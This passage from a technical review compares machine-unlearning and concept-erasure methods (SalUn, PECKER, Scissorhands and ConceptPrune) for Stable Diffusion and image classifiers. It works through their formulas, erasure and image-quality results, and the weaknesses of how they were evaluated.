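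With these settings, SalUn changes a very large number of Stable Diffusion's weights, but only slightly. If an epoch covers all 1,600 images, it takes 200 steps, and the whole run takes 1,000. Adam rescales gradients so that a weight rarely moves by much more than the learning rate in one step, so even a weight that moved in the same direction at every step would change by only about $1{,}000\times10^{-5}=0.01$.

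The edit is also limited to the U-Net. *SalUn Stable Diffusion v1.4 checkpoints*, a collection of five converted SalUn models on Hugging Face, contains only U-Net weights and uses the original Stable Diffusion for the other components. The text encoder therefore still turns the word "nude" into the same vectors, and the changed U-Net has to respond to them differently.

Other implementations can differ from the published method. RamailoTech's package trains for one epoch by default and updates only the cross-attention layers. It also applies a guidance scale of 7.5 when computing the loss for the mask, whereas Fan and colleagues' formula uses the prediction without guidance. If the mask covers the whole U-Net, training only the cross-attention layers updates well under half of the weights. Results obtained with the package's default settings therefore do not represent SalUn as Fan and colleagues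 tested it.

### The original results

Fan and colleagues published their results in 2023, and the models they tested are now old. On the CIFAR-10 diffusion model, with airplanes as the forgotten class, SalUn reached a UA of 100% and an FID of 11.21 on the remaining classes. The retrained model and ESD also reached a UA of 100%, with FIDs of 11.69 and 17.37 respectively. (In the text, Fan and colleagues put SalUn's UA 0.84% below ESD's, which contradicts their table.) SalUn's FID is only about half a point lower than the retrained model's, and the aim was to match that model, so the difference is no reason to prefer SalUn to retraining.

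Their main test on Stable Diffusion used Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognized classes from the ImageNet photo collection, such as church, parachute and garbage truck. They erased one class at a time, then generated images from the prompt "an image of" followed by the class name. The averages were:

| Method | UA (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 99.82% | 1.22 |
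| ESD | 99.40% | 1.49 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 42.54% | 1.30 |

The difference in UA between SalUn and ESD is very small. All the per-class scores are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests 500 images per class. If so, the classifier still recognized the erased object in 9 of SalUn's 5,000 images and 30 of ESD's, and 16 of those 30 showed chain saws. SalUn had the higher UA for five classes, ESD had the higher UA for two, and they tied on three.

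SalUn had a lower, and so better, FID than ESD for six classes and a higher one for four. SalUn's worst FID was 2.53, for erasing "tench", a kind of fish, where ESD scored 1.22. ESD's worst was 2.71, for erasing "garbage truck", where SalUn scored 0.91. Fan and colleagues write that Forget-Me-Not had the lowest FID, but in their table SalUn has the lowest average and Forget-Me-Not is best for only two classes. SalUn still compares clearly better overall, because Forget-Me-Not mostly failed to erase anything.

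The nudity test used images generated from I2P, the benchmark of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, and the detector NudeNet counted exposed body parts. SalUn produced the fewest flagged images in every category. ESD came second, and SalUn's advantage over it was largest for male and female breasts. SalUn had trained on a single pair of prompts, so its effect evidently extended to quite different wordings.

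The count of flagged images would fall whether the model had learned to draw people clothed or had become worse at drawing bodies, so the count alone can't be used to tell which happened.

### The soft threshold

The soft version of SalUn has no fixed mask and instead pulls every weight back towards its original value after each gradient step. If $d_i=\theta_i-\theta_{o,i}$ is how far a weight has moved, the rule is

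$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_{o,i}+\mathrm{sign}(d_i)\,\max(|d_i|-\tau,\,0)$$

Here $\tau$, the size of the pull, is the step size times the strength of the penalty. With $\tau=0.01$, a weight that moved by 0.03 keeps a change of 0.02, and a weight that moved by −0.006 returns to its original value. A weight therefore stays away from its original value only if the erasing loss pushes it hard and consistently.

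Fan and colleagues got the best results when the penalty started strong and declined linearly. This schedule could make the soft version less sparse, as they suspect, but they don't report its sparsity. In the last few steps, the penalty is close to zero and barely pulls weights back toward their original values, so weights that had stayed at those values for most of the run can still change.

They dropped the soft version because its average gap to retraining was larger. When a classifier had to forget a random half of its training data, the gap was 4.30 percentage points, compared with 2.65 for the fixed mask. Much of the difference comes from one of the four measures in the average, a membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether an example was in the training data. The score is the share of forgotten examples that the attack classifies as not in the training data, and the goal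 is to match the retrained model's score. With a tenth of the data to forget, retraining scored 12.88%, the fixed mask 14.39% and the soft version 19.49%. On the other three measures, the soft version was closer to retraining, with an average gap of 0.72 points against 1.03 for the fixed mask. With half of the data to forget, those gaps were 1.66 and 2.77.

The case for the fixed mask is stronger when the classifier has to forget a whole class, which is more like erasing a concept. The classifier then misclassified 99.91% of the forget set with the fixed mask and 97.13% with the soft version, and both matched retraining on the membership attack. Fan and colleagues therefore had reason to prefer the fixed mask for concepts, but they report scores for the soft version only on classifiers, and it remains largely untested on image generators.

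### PECKER's complaint about unfocused updates

In *PECKER*, Ma, Deng and colleagues (2026) use SalUn's mask in a different training scheme, mainly to make erasure faster. They argue that existing methods are slow and unstable to train because they adjust weights indiscriminately, and that the model should forget in fewer steps if training updates only the weights that matter most for the target.

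However, Ma and colleagues also say that diffusion models encode concepts across many connected layers rather than in specific parameters. If so, there may be no compact set of critical weights for a mask to select.

PECKER also claims that the mask reduces unnecessary gradient computation, but its algorithm computes the full gradient before multiplying it by the mask. Standard software can't easily skip the computation for individual weights scattered through a layer, so any speedup has to come from needing fewer training steps.

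PECKER selects its critical parameters by applying a threshold to SalUn's score, the absolute gradient of the noise-prediction loss on the forget set. Ma and colleagues don't give the threshold's value. SalUn computes the mask once, whereas PECKER's pseudocode recomputes it in every iteration from the current generator. The mask can therefore change with the model, but each step needs another forward and backward pass.

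### PECKER's training objective

The training scheme comes from Score Forgetting Distillation (SFD), published in 2025. Distillation trains one network to reproduce the output of another. Here the new network generates an image in a single step, while an ordinary diffusion model takes dozens or hundreds. The user chooses a cover class $c_o$ to replace the erased class $c_f$. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, cars replace airplanes.

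Three networks start from the original diffusion model: a frozen copy with weights $\phi$, the generator with weights $\theta$, and the fake score network with weights $\psi$, which learns what the generator's current images look like.

In each iteration, the generator makes one image $x_r$ for a retained class $c_r$ and one image $x_f$ for the erased class. The program adds noise to both, giving $z_r$ and $z_f$, and trains the fake score network to restore the clean images. Leaving out the factors that weight the noise levels, its loss is

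$$L_\psi=\lVert x_\psi(z_r,c_r)-x_r\rVert_2^2+\lVert x_\psi(z_f,c_f)-x_f\rVert_2^2$$

where $x_\psi$ is the network's estimate of the clean image. The generator then trains on the sum of a term for keeping and a term for forgetting:

$$L_\theta=\ell(c_r,c_r)+\ell(c_o,c_f)$$

Both terms have the same form. For a target class $a$ and a prompted class $b$,

$$\ell(a,b)=w_t\left[(1-\xi)\lVert Q\rVert_2^2+Q^{T}\big(x_\psi(z_t,b,t)-x\big)\right]$$

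$$Q=x_\phi(z_t,a,t)-x_\psi(z_t,b,t)$$

Here $x$ is the generator's image, $z_t$ is its noisy version, $w_t$ depends on the noise level, and $\xi$ is usually 1 or 1.2. The vector $Q$ is the difference between the original model's restoration of the image for class $a$ and the fake score network's restoration for class $b$. In the forgetting term, this is the difference between a car as the original model would restore it and what the generator currently draws for "airplane".

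With $\xi=1$, the squared term disappears. In the remaining term, the image $x$ has a minus sign, so the most direct effect of gradient descent is to move $x$ in the direction of $Q$. This moves the image for "airplane" closer to the original model's cars and away from what the generator has been generating. In the keeping term, $a$ and $b$ are the same retained class, so the generator learns to generate that class as the original model would.

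This objective avoids two weaknesses in SalUn's formula. The target comes from a frozen model, so drift in the replacement concept towards the erased one can't close the gap. The training images also come from the current generator, so when "airplane" starts to produce half-formed cars, training continues on those. SalUn uses the same forget images throughout training.

PECKER uses the mask more loosely, however. SalUn masks the gradients of both loss terms, so half of the model keeps its original weights. PECKER masks the updates for the erased class but lets the updates for retained classes change every weight. A weight with a zero in the mask can therefore still end up far from its original value, and the update fraction says nothing about how much of the final model has changed. (The pseudocode assigns the two kinds of update to separate copies of the weights and returns only one copy,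 but Ma and colleagues describe a single generator that receives both.)

The PECKER paper calls its method data-free because it needs none of the original training data. But the mask requires a forget set, so this is true only if that set consists of generated images. The score measures how well the generator predicts noise, while training turns the generator into a network that produces finished images in one step. As training continues, the score may therefore become a poorer guide to which weights the generator uses to draw the concept.

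### PECKER's results

PECKER adds a mask to SFD, so SFD is the most informative baseline. For celebrities and inappropriate images, Ma and colleagues compared PECKER with a two-stage version of SFD. STL-10 has ten classes, like CIFAR-10, but larger images.

| Test | Measure | SFD | PECKER |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, airplane | UA (higher is better) | 93.72% | 98.76% |
| | FID (lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.81 |
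| STL-10, airplane | UA (higher is better) | 99.15% | 99.54% |
| | FID (lower is better) | 20.84 | 19.49 |
| Brad Pitt | recognition score (lower is better) | 2.5% | 0.41% |
| | images without a face (lower is better) | 1.76% | 18.9% |
| Angelina Jolie | recognition score (lower is better) | 1.06% | 2.86% |
| | images without a face (lower is better) | 1.92% | 15.1% |
| I2P prompts | inappropriate images (lower is better) | 11.03% | 3.18% |

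On CIFAR-10, PECKER erased airplanes more thoroughly than SFD, with almost the same image quality. SFD's UA fluctuated a lot between 25,000 and 50,000 training steps, so the five-point difference in UA may depend partly on when training stopped. PECKER's UA stayed high and steady over the same period, which fits the claim that the mask stabilizes training.

PECKER's STL-10 results look less favorable when compared with other methods. SalUn had an FID of 14.63, well below PECKER's 19.49, though Ma and colleagues list no UA for it. Their retrained models also have oddly high FIDs of 303.34 on CIFAR-10 and 273.93 on STL-10, while Fan and colleagues' retrained CIFAR-10 model had an FID of 11.69. FIDs from different papers are rarely comparable, but a gap this large suggests that Ma and colleagues' retrained models failed or that the scores cover different images. In either case, the FIDs of these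 retrained models can't serve as a reference for how well a method preserves other classes.

For the celebrity tests, Ma and colleagues replaced Brad Pitt with "a middle-aged man" and Angelina Jolie with "a middle-aged woman". They generated 1,000 images for each and ran a celebrity detector on them. The recognition score is the detector's average probability for the celebrity across the images with a face. PECKER did better than SFD on Pitt and worse on Jolie.

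PECKER also produced many more images without any face. The original Stable Diffusion left out the face in 10.4% of the Pitt images and 11.7% of the Jolie images. PECKER raised both figures, while SFD lowered them to below 2%. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their model forgets partly by removing facial features. This is over-forgetting, since a picture of a middle-aged man should normally have a face, and a mask is supposed to prevent this kind of damage.

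The largest improvement came on the I2P prompts. Ma and colleagues generated ten images per prompt and checked them with the NudeNet and Q16 detectors. The original model produced inappropriate images 28.54% of the time, ESD-u 16.94%, SFD 11.03% and PECKER 3.18%. Part of PECKER's gain may not come from the mask, because Ma and colleagues also used negative prompting, which steers images away from unwanted keywords by putting them in place of the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance. They report no FID or CLIP score for this model. Because faces were missing in the celebrity test, researchers should also check whether the model with this low rate still draws people properly.

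The evidence on training time counts steps and images processed but includes no running times. On CIFAR-10, PECKER's FID fell faster than SFD's between 10,000 and 30,000 steps. For nudity, Ma and colleagues evaluated PECKER after 100,000 images, whereas SFD's developers had used 300,000. The extra pass for the mask would have to triple the time per image to cancel that saving, which is unlikely. But SFD may have reached a similar result long before the end of its run. Ma and colleagues show sample pictures from both methods at 100,000 images but give no I2P score for SFD at that point, so the size of the speedup for nudity is unknown.

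## Reinitializing the most sensitive weights, then repairing the model: Scissorhands

Scissorhands, which Wu and Harandi presented at the ECCV computer vision conference in 2024, can change any weight in the model, whereas SalUn leaves the frozen half exactly as it was. Scissorhands uses its saliency score only in the first stage, trimming, which overwrites the weights most sensitive to the forget set with random values. The second stage, repairing, trains the whole network to restore its performance on everything outside the forget set.

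Wu and Harandi wanted an unlearning method that needs only a small part of the remaining training data. Most methods need all of it, and few organizations can store it forever.

### Trimming

The score is connection sensitivity, the product of a weight and its gradient on the forget set. In the earlier four-weight example, it selected weights 2 and 3, whose values were −0.9 and 2.0. Trimming would replace those values with random draws, perhaps 0.03 and −0.01, and leave the other two weights unchanged. Unlike fine-tuning, which would move the selected weights in small steps to reduce the erasing loss, trimming changes them by a large amount in one step, without using a loss. It also destroys whatever those weights contributed to other content.

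Trimming needs few images. On CIFAR-100, 3% of the forget set was enough, which is about 150 images if Wu and Harandi used their usual setting of forgetting a random tenth of the 50,000 training images. An earlier draft of the paper reports that about 5% was enough to forget two classes of SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos.

### Repairing, and how the projection works

The obvious repair is to fine-tune the trimmed model on the retain set. But forget and retain images have a lot in common, so training on one can bring back performance on the other. The repair objective therefore lowers the retain loss and raises the forget loss together:

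$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta;\mathcal{D}_r)-\lambda L(\theta;\mathcal{D}_f)$$

$\lambda$ sets the weight of the forgetting term. If it is too small, a step can lower the forget loss because the retain term outweighs the term meant to raise it. Scissorhands prevents this by correcting the gradient before each step.

Write $g_o$ for the gradient of the whole objective and $g_f$ for the gradient of the forget loss. If the weights move by $-\eta g$, the forget loss changes by about $-\eta\,g^{T}g_f$. It doesn't fall, to first order, as long as $g^{T}g_f$ is zero or negative. Scissorhands looks for the direction closest to the desired one that meets this condition:

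$$\min_g\;\tfrac12\lVert g-g_o\rVert_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad g^{T}g_f\le 0$$

To solve this, add the constraint to the objective with a multiplier $v\ge 0$, giving $\tfrac12\lVert g-g_o\rVert_2^2+v\,g^{T}g_f$. Setting the derivative with respect to $g$ to zero gives

$$g=g_o-v\,g_f$$

If $g_o$ already meets the condition, no correction is necessary and $v=0$. Otherwise the closest permitted direction lies on the boundary, where $g^{T}g_f=0$. Substituting $g_o-v\,g_f$ for $g$ and solving for $v$ covers this case, and the two cases combine into

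$$v=\max\left(0,\;\frac{g_o^{T}g_f}{\lVert g_f\rVert_2^2}\right)$$

Wu and Harandi solve the dual problem, which has one unknown instead of one per weight. Their proof has a sign error that matters to anyone implementing the method from the paper. In the printed version, $v$ maximizes $\tfrac12\lVert g_f\rVert_2^2v^2-g_o^{T}g_f\,v$, but it should minimize this expression, which grows without limit as $v$ grows.

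Take a model with two weights, and let $g_f=(1,0)$ and $g_o=(0.5,1)$. The forget loss depends only on the first weight, at least for small changes. An ordinary step of $-\eta(0.5,1)$ would lower that weight and reduce the forget loss by about $0.5\eta$, so the model would relearn a little of what it was meant to lose. The inner product of the two gradients is 0.5 and the squared length of $g_f$ is 1, so $v=0.5$ and

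$$g=(0.5,1)-0.5\,(1,0)=(0,1)$$

The corrected step changes only the second weight. The step's inner product with $g_f$ is zero, so the forget loss stays the same to first order. The objective still improves, but by about $\eta$ instead of $1.25\eta$.

If $g_o$ were $(-0.5,1)$, the step would already raise the forget loss by about $0.5\eta$, so the projection would leave the step unchanged. The projection only prevents the step from lowering the forget loss, so any increase comes from $\lambda$.

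The connection between the two becomes clearer with $g_r$, the gradient of the retain loss alone. Since $g_o=g_r-\lambda g_f$, the corrected gradient is

$$g=g_r-\max\left(\lambda,\;\frac{g_r^{T}g_f}{\lVert g_f\rVert_2^2}\right)g_f$$

In effect, the projection raises $\lambda$ for a single step whenever the chosen value is too low. Repair is hard when the two gradients point in nearly the same direction and $\lambda$ is small, because the subtraction then removes almost all of $g_r$. This is more likely when the forget set is a random sample of the training data than when it is a distinct concept.

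The protection holds only to first order. Each step has a finite size and the loss surface is curved, so the forget loss can still fall slightly. The gradient also comes from a small batch of forget images, and a step that leaves the loss unchanged on those images may change it on others.

The optimizer can weaken the protection further. Wu and Harandi trained their classifiers with stochastic gradient descent but used Adam for Stable Diffusion, and Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately. Suppose $g_f=(1,1)$ and the projected gradient is $(1,-1)$, so their inner product is zero. If Adam halves the second entry relative to the first, the step follows $(1,-0.5)$, the inner product becomes 0.5, and the forget loss falls. It would take experiments to show whether this happens often enough to matter.

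The earlier draft's repair rule took a trial step that raised the forget loss, computed the retain gradient at the new point, and applied that gradient to the weights from before the trial step. For a small step, this gradient is approximately $g_r+\eta H_r g_f$, where $H_r$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the retain loss. The forget set therefore affects the update only through the second-order term, without which the rule is ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set. The projection in the published version is a much more direct safeguard.

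### Results on classifiers

Most of the experiments use image classifiers, for which a retrained model is available. The table gives the gap to the retrained model in percentage points, averaged over four measures: accuracy on forgotten, retained and test images, and the score of a membership inference attack. Lower is better. For CelebAMask-HQ, a collection of face photos, the task was to forget people rather than random images.

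| Forgotten | Dataset | SalUn | Scissorhands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of images | SVHN | 3.99 | 1.43 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 10.45 | 4.11 |
| 50% of images | SVHN | 2.66 | 3.21 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 2.18 | 3.29 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 8.54 | 15.08 |
| 10% of people | CelebAMask-HQ | 2.93 | 2.82 |
| 50% of people | CelebAMask-HQ | 14.45 | 2.01 |

Scissorhands came closer than SalUn to matching a retrained model when the forget set was a tenth of the images, but SalUn came closer when it was half. On CIFAR-100 with half the images forgotten, Scissorhands classified only 84.64% of the retained images correctly, compared with 98.89% for SalUn, so the repair stage didn't fully restore the model's accuracy. Scissorhands did better with faces. After forgetting half of the people, its classifier still recognized only 0.76% of their photos, compared with 54.90% for SalUn's.

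The SVHN comparison at 10% is less convincing than it looks. Fan and colleagues had measured an average gap of only 0.53 for SalUn in the same kind of test. The two groups used quite different retrained models as references: Fan and colleagues' classified 95.56% of the test images correctly, and Wu and Harandi's 91.17%. SalUn scored 93.59% in Wu and Harandi's comparison, so part of its gap comes from being more accurate than the reference. Its results there also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of almost five points on the forgotten images.

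Scissorhands is slower than SalUn. On CIFAR-10 it took 18.2% of the time needed for retraining, compared with 7.5% for SalUn. Wu and Harandi attribute this to training the whole network instead of only the selected weights. But a mask saves little computation per step, as with PECKER, so a more likely reason is the projection, which needs a separate gradient for the forget loss.

### What the ablations found

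Wu and Harandi tested the parts of the method on a CIFAR-10 classifier that had to forget a random tenth of its training data. The first row below is for comparison, and the second shows the standard method.

| Model | Forgotten images right | Test images right | Retained images right | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 94.81% | 94.26% | 100% | – |
| Uniform random values, projection | 95.40% | 92.92% | 98.93% | 1.62 |
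| Uniform random values, no projection | 98.14% | 93.14% | 99.73% | 2.92 |
| Gaussian random values, projection | 94.68% | 92.13% | 97.94% | 1.80 |
| Zeros, projection | 96.10% | 92.92% | 99.09% | 1.96 |
| Ones, no projection | 84.28% | 83.38% | 87.18% | 10.46 |

Without the projection, the repaired model classified 98.14% of the forgotten images correctly, compared with 94.81% for a model trained without them. Repair had evidently restored much of what trimming removed. With the projection, the figure was 95.40%, and test accuracy was 0.22 points lower.

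The new values mattered much less, provided they were sensible. Zeros worked about as well as either kind of random value, and the three differed by less than the variation between runs. Connection sensitivity estimates the effect of setting a weight to zero, while Scissorhands sets it to something else, but these results remove most of the concern about that mismatch.

Setting the weights to one worked very badly, which isn't surprising because most weights in such a network are much smaller than one. Wu and Harandi say that using ones made it hard to find a viable solution to the projection problem. The row with ones therefore differs from the standard method in both the reset value and the lack of projection, but its gap is also far larger than that of the other row without projection.

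Scissorhands also varied $k$, which is probably the share of weights that trimming keeps. Lowering $k$ reduced accuracy on every set, not only the forget set, because trimming then overwrites more weights. Accuracy on retained and test images peaked at $\lambda = 0.05$, and larger values lowered accuracy on the forgotten images.

All of these tests used connection sensitivity to select the weights. None compared this with overwriting the same number of randomly chosen weights, so they don't show whether the selection helps beyond the effect of damaging part of the network before repair.

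### Erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion

For Stable Diffusion 1.4, Wu and Harandi generated about 400 forget images from the prompts "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual", and about 400 retain images from "a person wearing clothes". They trained both SalUn and Scissorhands for five epochs, with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 16.

If an epoch covers both sets of images, it takes 50 steps, so the whole run takes only 250. By the same estimate as for SalUn, a weight could move by only about 0.0025 in total. A weight of 0.9 that trimming had reset to nearly zero would still be nearly zero after the repair. The repair has to compensate for the reset weights through small changes across the network.

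The SalUn model in this comparison also got less training than the one in SalUn's original nudity experiment, which took about 1,000 steps at the same learning rate if counted the same way. The training prompts were different too.

Wu and Harandi tested the models on two sets of images. The first contained 1,000 images generated from the four training prompts, which only tests whether the model avoids nudity in response to words it was trained on. The second contained one image for each I2P prompt. They used NudeNet, with a detection threshold of 0.6, to count exposed body parts in both sets, and reported the counts as percentage changes from the original model. The comparison also included Stable Diffusion 2.1, which was trained on data filtered for nudity.

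On the I2P prompts, Scissorhands did better than SalUn for exposed feet and worse for exposed female breasts and genitalia, the categories that matter most here. Wu and Harandi argue that the real difference is small because the detector was often wrong. It flagged nine of the 4,703 images for exposed female breasts, and they judged seven of these to be false alarms, which would leave two genuine cases. Their objection to the raw counts is reasonable, but a fair comparison would also need the same manual check of SalUn's images, preferably by someone who didn't know which model had produced them.

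The case for Scissorhands is stronger on image quality. Wu and Harandi used 30,000 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photos, to generate images with both nudity-erased models. They report a separate test on Imagenette.

| Test | Measure | SalUn | Scissorhands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity erased, COCO captions | FID (lower is better) | 25.06 | 19.45 |
| | CLIP score (higher is better) | 28.91 | 30.73 |
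| Object class erased, Imagenette | FID (lower is better) | 1.49 | 1.09 |
| | CLIP score (higher is better) | 31.92 | 31.02 |
| | UA (higher is better) | 100% | 100% |

After erasing nudity, Scissorhands had a better FID than SalUn, and its images matched their captions more closely. The table doesn't include the original Stable Diffusion, so we can't tell from these figures how much quality either method lost. On Imagenette the two methods were close, with a better FID for Scissorhands and a better CLIP score for SalUn.

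On COCO, Scissorhands preserved more of the other content than SalUn, although it let all the weights change and SalUn kept half of them fixed. This doesn't fit well with the idea that freezing weights is what protects other content. Both methods used the same narrow retain set of clothed people, but their erasing losses differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the mask. The result also comes from the developers of one of the two methods, so independent measurements of Scissorhands matter more here than further results from the same paper.

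### Does SalUn memorize what it should forget?

Wu and Harandi also object to random labeling itself. A classifier trained to call a particular photo of a cat a truck may memorize the photo with its wrong label. The photo would then still influence the model, even though accuracy on the forget set had dropped as intended. SalUn's mask doesn't help with this, since it only determines which weights store the wrong answer.

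The Scissorhands paper's main evidence is a relearning test. The test fine-tunes classifiers on a random tenth of the training data that they had forgotten, and counts the epochs until accuracy on those images returns to the original 100%. Averaged over four runs, SalUn needed 24.25 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 41.5 on CIFAR-100, while Scissorhands needed more than 200 on both.

We can't learn much about wrong labels from this big difference in relearning time. On CIFAR-10, SalUn's classifier still got 98.07% of the forget set right, so it can have memorized wrong labels for at most 2% of the images. It also had less than two points of accuracy to regain, while Scissorhands had 4.6. On CIFAR-100, SalUn had about 11 points to regain and Scissorhands 31. These different starting points probably explain some of the difference in relearning time.

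A long relearning time isn't necessarily a good sign either. On CIFAR-100, the Scissorhands model classified 68.76% of the forgotten images correctly, compared with 75.13% for the retrained model, so Scissorhands made the model worse on those images than if it had never been trained on them. The relearning test covered only SalUn and Scissorhands, not a retrained model, so we can't tell whether 41 epochs is too few or 200 too many.

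The membership attack results support the charge somewhat better. On CIFAR-100, the attack classified 74.66% of the forgotten images as outside SalUn's training data, compared with 50.22% for the retrained model. The forgotten images resembled training data less than images the classifier had never seen, probably because training on wrong labels had lowered its confidence on the forgotten images. This difference is a trace of the forget set, although a much weaker one than a memorized label.

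Independent work on forgetting whole classes is more relevant, because in that setting random labeling does reduce accuracy on the forget set to zero or nearly zero. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) froze the internal features of several unlearned classifiers and trained a new final layer, called a linear probe, on top of them. If the probe can identify the forgotten class, the features still contain information that distinguishes it. The table gives the probe's accuracy on the forgotten classes. NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent on the forget set with training on the retain set, much like Scissorhands' repair objective without the projection.

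| Dataset | Classes forgotten | Retrained | SalUn | NegGrad+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 77.35% | 92.57% | 67.09% |
| | 3 | 67.33% | 89.63% | 73.91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 85.20% | 77.80% | 67.20% |
| | 10 | 60.94% | 72.66% | 62.32% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1 | 46.40% | 55.60% | 58.00% |
| | 20 | 30.36% | 56.52% | 54.68% |

SalUn's features revealed more about the forgotten classes than the retrained model's in five of the six settings. With one CIFAR-10 class forgotten, the probe on SalUn's features almost matched the original model's 94.02%. Random labeling without a mask gave practically the same result, 92.49%, which points to the labels rather than the mask as the cause. NegGrad+ left less information than SalUn in five of the six settings, so Wu and Harandi may well be right that raising the forget loss erases more deeply than assigning wrong labels. However, Gao and colleagues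 didn't test Scissorhands itself.

They found that the features of the forgotten class stayed largely intact, but the final layer no longer lined up with them. The classifier still distinguishes cats from everything else but no longer outputs the label "cat". This explanation also differs from memorization, since the class would be easy to recover even if the model had memorized none of the individual photos.

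The argument has to be different for image generators, because SalUn gives every nude image the same replacement prompt and the noise changes each time an image is used. There are therefore no arbitrary image–label pairs to memorize.

SalUn's loss has so little effect at low noise levels that SalUn could weaken the link between the word and the picture while leaving intact the ability to finish a nude picture that is already half visible. Gao and colleagues found something similar in classifiers, where the knowledge survived and only its connection to the output changed. Scissorhands' objective, applied to a diffusion model as written, raises the prediction error on the forget images at every noise level, so it works directly against that ability. If this reasoning is right, SalUn's erasure should be easier to undo than Scissorhands' in Stable Diffusion too, but Wu and Harandi ran their relearning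 test only on classifiers.

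## Zeroing neurons and solving for sparse edits: ConceptPrune, P-ESD, Forget It All and SPACE

ConceptPrune, P-ESD and Forget It All need no repair stage, unlike Scissorhands. They set far fewer weights to zero and leave the rest at their original values. SPACE also produces a model with many zeros, but does so by solving for new weights in the layers that take the prompt as input.

A unit in a neural network adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight:

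$$y_i=\sum_j W_{ij}x_j$$

Fine-tuning adjusts $W_{ij}$ so that the sum is correct for the training prompts. A different prompt can still produce an input $x_j$ that makes the term $W_{ij}x_j$ large. If $W_{ij}$ is zero, the term is zero for every prompt. This is the main attraction of zeroing, although the concept may still reach $y_i$ through other weights. The drawback is that zeroing removes everything the weight did, whereas fine-tuning can look for a value that suits both the erased and the retained content.

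ConceptPrune and Forget It All use "neuron" to mean a single weight, while the P-ESD paper uses it in the more usual sense of a unit's output.

### How ConceptPrune selects weights

Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024), in *ConceptPrune*, looked for concepts in the feed-forward layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. These layers process each image location separately, in two steps:

$$h=\sigma(W_1 z),\qquad z'=W_2 h$$

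The first matrix and a nonlinear function $\sigma$ turn the input $z$ into hidden activations $h$, and the second matrix combines these into the output. The U-Net has 16 such layers, and ConceptPrune changes only the second matrix in each.

The score comes from Wanda, a method for shrinking language models. It multiplies the size of a weight by the size of the activation that the weight receives:

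$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\lVert h_j\rVert_2$$

where $\lVert h_j\rVert_2$ is the norm of hidden activation $j$ over all prompts and image locations. Wanda removes the lowest-scoring weights in each row of the matrix, and ConceptPrune removes some of the highest-scoring ones. Unlike the gradient-based scores, this one needs only forward passes through the model.

Chavhan and colleagues compute the score twice, once for prompts with the concept and once for the same prompts without it. For Van Gogh, a pair looks like "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" and "a cat"; for nudity, it looks like "a photo of a naked man" and "a photo of a man". They use the same random starting noise for both prompts in a pair, so any difference in the activations comes from the wording.

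At each denoising step, ConceptPrune selects a weight if its score with the concept is in the top $k$% of its row and higher than its score without the concept. The weight is the same in both scores, so the second condition only requires hidden activation $j$ to be larger, by any amount, when the concept is present.

An example with one row of four weights, and $k$ set to 50%, shows how the conditions interact:

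| Weight | Value | Activation with concept | Activation without | Score with concept | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | yes |
| 2 | −0.1 | 9 | 5 | 0.9 | no |
| 3 | 0.3 | 4 | 4.5 | 1.2 | no |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | no |

Weight 3 has the highest score, but its activation falls when the concept is present. Weight 2 receives the activation that responds most strongly to the concept, but its score narrowly misses the top half. ConceptPrune ranks weights by their general importance and then uses the concept only as a yes-or-no test, so it can miss weights that are quite specific to the concept and select general ones.

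The model uses the same weights in all 50 denoising steps, but its activations change from step to step, so each step has its own mask. ConceptPrune combines the masks from the early steps with a logical OR, which zeroes a weight if any of those steps selected it. Masks from the first ten steps were enough for styles and objects, and masks from the first nine were enough for nudity. Chavhan and colleagues suggest that the model determines style and objects early and adds fine detail later.

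ConceptPrune sets $k$ to 2% for styles and objects and 1% for nudity. Ten masks of 2% could cover up to 20% of a matrix, but the combined masks covered only about 1% to 3%, so the steps must have selected mostly the same weights. In total, ConceptPrune zeroes roughly 0.12% of the model.

### What ConceptPrune erases and what it damages

The main results compare ConceptPrune with ESD and UCE. The object results are averages over the ten Imagenette classes, erased one at a time, and the style results are averages over five painters.

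| Test | Measure | ESD | UCE | ConceptPrune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | UA (higher is better) | 87.5% | 97.3% | 98.2% |
| | other classes recognized (higher is better) | 66.9% | 80.2% | 80.4% |
| Styles | match with the painter's prompts (lower is better) | 34.1 | 32.8 | 26.9 |
| | COCO FID (lower is better) | 15.9 | 15.7 | 16.9 |
| | COCO CLIP score (higher is better) | 30.7 | 31.3 | 29.9 |
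| Nudity | reduction in nude images (higher is better) | 88% | 85.6% | 94.1% |

ConceptPrune erased objects slightly more effectively than UCE, with no more damage to the other classes. On the I2P prompts, it produced only 47 nude images.

The style results are less clearly favorable. ConceptPrune removed the most style, but its COCO images had worse FID and CLIP scores than those of ESD and UCE. The original model had an FID of 14.5 and a CLIP score of 31.3. The erasure measure also does not penalize destructive methods. The test prompts combine a painting's title with the painter's name, so an image that loses the painting's subject scores as well as one that loses only the style.

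Imagenette has no closely related classes, but Chavhan and colleagues noticed that erasing "English springer", a breed of dog, also removed some related breeds.

They also tried zeroing the weights that were *less* active with the concept than without it. For Van Gogh, this removed the objects in the pictures and kept the style. This is a good check that the comparison runs in the right direction, but they show it only in sample images.

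In another experiment, they looked for weights that were more active for "a man" than for "a woman", or the reverse, and zeroed them. The model then switched the gender of the person shown in an average of 87% of cases across 35 professions. Sometimes the person disappeared, especially for professions that the original model associates strongly with one gender.

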